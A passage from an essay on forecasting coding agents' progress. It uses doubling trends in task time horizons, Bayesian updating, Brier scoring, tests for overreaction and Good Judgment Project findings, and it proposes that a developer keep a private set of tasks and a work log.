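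A precise question can still miss what matters to the developer. Someone has already decided that these 20 tasks are worth doing and what a good result looks like, so an agent could pass the test and still be no help in deciding what to build. The developer can add a cruder question, such as whether the team will give agents more than half of its four-hour tasks in November 2027. This is closer to the developer's concern, but it can't replace the test because the answer will depend on budgets and habits as well as ability.

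### Starting from the trend

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, or the past trend. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, taught its volunteers to look for one before considering the details of a case. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the training, which took about 45 minutes.

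For the developer, the base rate is the trend in time horizons. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends counting growth in doublings. Suppose that, after recent work, the developer thinks today's agent is equally likely to have a 50% horizon of two hours or four hours on the team's tasks.

The latest doubling time on METR's tasks is 3.6 months, and OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks imply about five months. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was seven months. The table applies each doubling time to the team's tasks, using the slope of about 0.57 from GPT-5's success curve. The lower figure in each pair assumes today's horizon is two hours.

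| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in a year | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 20 or 40 hours | 79% or 87% |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 11 or 21 hours | 69% or 80% |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 7 or 13 hours | 60% or 73% |
| No more growth | 0 | 2 or 4 hours | 36% or 50% |

Trends can break, so the developer gives a 10% chance to no more growth and 30% to each of the other rows. If the tasks are unrelated, the agent then has a 53% chance of completing at least 15 of the 20 and an 87% chance of completing at least 11. Two colleagues could therefore argue about the pace of AI progress when they only disagree about whether "most" means 11 tasks or 15.

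The trend can't show whether 10% is the right allowance for a break. If the developer made it 30% and shared the rest equally, the forecast would fall from 53% to 42%. The forecast still depends on judgement, but colleagues can now see where it enters and dispute that number.

A forecast of a quantity needs a range as well as a best guess. On the developer's assumptions, the horizon in a year has a median of about 13 hours and an 80% range of roughly 4 to 40 hours. A single figure would hide how wide that range is.

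### How much one failure should count

Now the agent botches a four-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would fail such a task 64% of the time, and one with a four-hour horizon would fail it 50% of the time. The ratio of these two figures, 1.28, is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for updating is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The failure therefore moves even odds to 1.28 to 1, or about 56:44, in favour of the two-hour horizon. A success would have moved them to 42:58. The failure lowers the forecast for next December by only about two percentage points.

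A failure that ruins an afternoon feels like much stronger evidence than that. But it would justify raising confidence in a two-hour horizon from 50% to 80% only if it were four times as likely with that horizon as with a four-hour one.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) documents this kind of mistake in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The agent's result on one task is weak evidence, but completing 14 of 20 unrelated four-hour tasks would be strong evidence and should move the developer from even odds to about 96% for the four-hour horizon.

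How much a forecast changes should depend on how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other, so the example does not mean that opinions should change slowly as a rule. If a new model really can do much more than the last one, a developer who moves the forecast by only two points after each new result will be wrong for months.

The calculation also has to include the right hypotheses. Even an agent with a two-hour horizon would fail ten unrelated four-hour tasks in a row only about 1% of the time. After such a run, the developer should consider a much shorter horizon instead of settling on two hours. The failures would be much weaker evidence if all ten tasks came from one awkward code base.

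Another known error is giving too little weight to earlier beliefs. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) modelled people who make this error and found that their opinions follow the most recent evidence and may never settle. This error alone doesn't explain large swings. A developer who forgot everything before the latest task, but judged that task correctly, would only alternate between 56% and 42% confidence in the two-hour horizon. Someone who loves agents one week and despises them the next must also be reading too much into each task.

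### Scoring forecasts and combining them

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If an enthusiastic colleague gives an event a 90% chance and a sceptical one gives it 25%, they score 0.01 and 0.56 respectively if it happens, and 0.81 and 0.06 if it doesn't.

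| | Forecast | Score if the agent passes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 53% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Enthusiast | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Sceptic | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Score of the average forecast | 56% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The average forecast scores 0.07 better than the average of the three individual scores, whatever happens. This gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree. The average forecast doesn't beat the best person in the group, but nobody will know who that is before December 2027.

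Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, and checking it takes many forecasts. Mellers and colleagues found that their volunteers were fairly well calibrated, except that when they said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) points out that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, so good calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of a team's tasks. Someone who gives every task a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A colleague who gives half of the tasks 90% and the other half 10%, and is right nine times out of ten, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09. The colleague knows which tasks suit the agent, and that knowledge also saves time when deciding which ones to give it.

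Some ways of combining forecasts are more accurate than a simple average. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* tested more than 2,400 people on 261 events and found that prediction market prices were more accurate than the mean of individual forecasts. However, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that giving more weight to people with good records made the combined forecasts more accurate than the markets. The Good Judgment Project's best formula also gave more weight to recent forecasts and moved the combined probability further from 50%.

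Pushing the average forecast towards 0% or 100% makes sense when each person knows something the others don't. Three teammates who have used the same agent on the same code base mostly share their evidence, so their agreement shouldn't make them much more confident. Having only a few forecasters needn't be a problem. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) found that small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger groups of less accurate ones. But a team needs a record of its members' forecasts to identify the best forecasters.

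### A test for overreaction

Suppose the developer's forecast goes from 20% to 80% after a good month, back to 20% after a bad one, and then to 80% again. Each change might have seemed reasonable at the time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to check such a sequence without knowing what evidence the person saw or what the right forecast would have been.

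Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. Here, three changes of 0.6 give a movement of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person assigns. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the person is sure. For someone who updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The developer's uncertainty was 0.16 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. Even if the developer then learned the answer for certain, the total fall would be 0.16, and the movement so far is nearly seven times that.

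The rule follows from a little algebra. If a forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational person can't expect their next forecast to be higher or lower, on average, than their current one, because then they should change the current one now. So q equals p on average, and the right-hand side averages zero.

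Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

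In any one case, though, movement can be well above or below the average. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound gives a rational person at most a 15% chance (0.16/1.08) of movement totalling 1.08 or more. This particular zigzag has a stricter bound. Someone who rationally says 20% has at most a one-in-four chance of ever saying 80%, because a one-in-four chance of reaching 80% already accounts for the whole 20%. The same limit applies to the fall back to 20% and the second rise to 80%, so the whole sequence has at most a 1 in 64 chance.

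How strongly this counts against the developer depends on how the case came to light. Among 10,000 perfectly rational developers, up to about 150 could go through the same swings, and they would have the most striking stories to tell online. Most swings are also smaller than this one. Going from 40% to 60%, back to 40% and up to 60% again gives a movement of only 0.12, half of the initial uncertainty of 0.24.

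Evidence of overreaction is much stronger when the same person's forecasts move too much on many questions. Augenblick and Rabin add up the movement and the falls in uncertainty across all the questions, then test whether the average difference between the two is zero. As a rule of thumb, they use this test only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known adds 0.25 to total movement on average, so the developer would need about a dozen such questions.

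They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 events by more than 3,000 people in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. On average, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a stable trait.

A developer who ignores all news about AI will still pass the test, because missing evidence doesn't by itself create excess movement. The test also works only for probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person if there is no limit on how extreme the possible outcomes are. A forecaster's changing best guess at the year of AGI therefore can't fail the test, although a changing probability of AGI by 2030 could.

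### Does any of this make people more accurate?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. Mellers and colleagues report on the project's first two years, when it scored forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for forecasts made around the middle of the time a question was open. Its figures are half the published ones, because the project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.

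| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.195 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.180 |
| In teams, no training | 0.160 |
| In teams, trained | 0.140 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.095 |

The superforecasters are a special case because the project chose them for being in the top 2% in the first year. If they had only been lucky, their advantage would have shrunk in the second year, but it didn't. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with about 1.5 for other people.

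Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit training with part of the project's advantage over a simple average of the crowd. Atanasov and colleagues report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by a modest 8–10% in each of the four years.

Atanasov and colleagues also studied how 515 forecasters changed their forecasts. The most accurate made frequent, small changes. Their scores averaged about 0.15 on the halved scale, compared with 0.22 for people who made rare, large changes. The average change was 20 percentage points, but among superforecasters it was 11.

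The data don't support advising people to make smaller changes to their forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better on their final forecasts with larger changes. People who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. A developer may get some of that benefit by starting from a base rate, but not by cautiously adjusting a bad first guess.

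Forecasts in the same tournament moved too much in total, yet most people would have gained from moving their forecasts further. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if people shift back and forth in response to minor news and then don't move far enough when decisive news arrives. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found this pattern elsewhere, but Atanasov and colleagues didn't test whether it explains their results.

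The tournament's lessons are less clearly useful for AI. Half of its questions lasted less than about three months, and where there was a clear status quo, it held 77% of the time, so volunteers could do well by assuming that little would change. In AI, the status quo is a trend of doubling several times a year, and someone who expects benchmark scores to stay the same will be badly wrong. This might help explain why superforecasters expected so little of AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large, sudden shifts are common.

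Base rates can also mislead in ordinary cases. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a fatal clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66. But events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a bad score on one question is weak evidence against the method.

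AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past accuracy in the same field first among the correlates of good forecasting, well ahead of expertise. So long experience with coding agents doesn't guarantee good forecasts about them. A developer who wants to know how far to trust their own forecasts needs a record of how accurate their earlier ones were.

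### A fixed set of tasks and a log

The 20 tasks in the developer's question can provide that record. The team's version history already contains finished work, often with a good indication of how long it took. For each task, the developer saves the code as it was before the work began, writes the instructions once and notes what the reviewer would accept. Whenever a major model comes out, the developer runs it on the same 20 tasks. If starting and checking each run takes 15 minutes, testing a model takes five hours.

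Only tasks that one model completes and the other fails help show which model is better. Suppose a new model completes six tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one completed. If the models were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. If the new model gained six tasks but lost two, the figure would be 29%, which is too weak a result to conclude that the new model is better.

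Rerunning the old model on a few of the tasks on the same day is a useful check. If its results have changed since last time, the cause may be chance or a fault in the service, and either could also affect the new model's results. The developer should keep the tasks private so that the answers don't end up in a model's training data. Including some tasks that take eight or sixteen hours, which today's agent usually fails, also helps. Otherwise the set will stop being informative once an agent can do nearly everything in it.

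Before each run, the developer writes down the probability that the agent will succeed on each task. Three new models would produce sixty Brier scores, enough for a first look at calibration, whereas the forecast for December 2027 will produce only one after a year of waiting. The scores could show that the developer is too confident after a good week, or judges bug fixes well but design work badly. It also helps to write a sentence of reasons beside each forecast, because even Lifland couldn't reconstruct why he had changed some of his.

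A fixed set of tasks can't measure how much time agents save, since nobody does those tasks by hand again. To measure that, the developer needs a log of everyday work that records the minutes spent instructing, checking and repairing, along with an estimate of how long each job would take by hand. It's better to write the estimate before starting than afterwards, when the result is known, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far off. It is more reliable to pick a few tasks each month and toss a coin to decide whether to do each one by hand. Many of the programmers in METR's second trial avoided doing this, so a developer may not keep it up for long.
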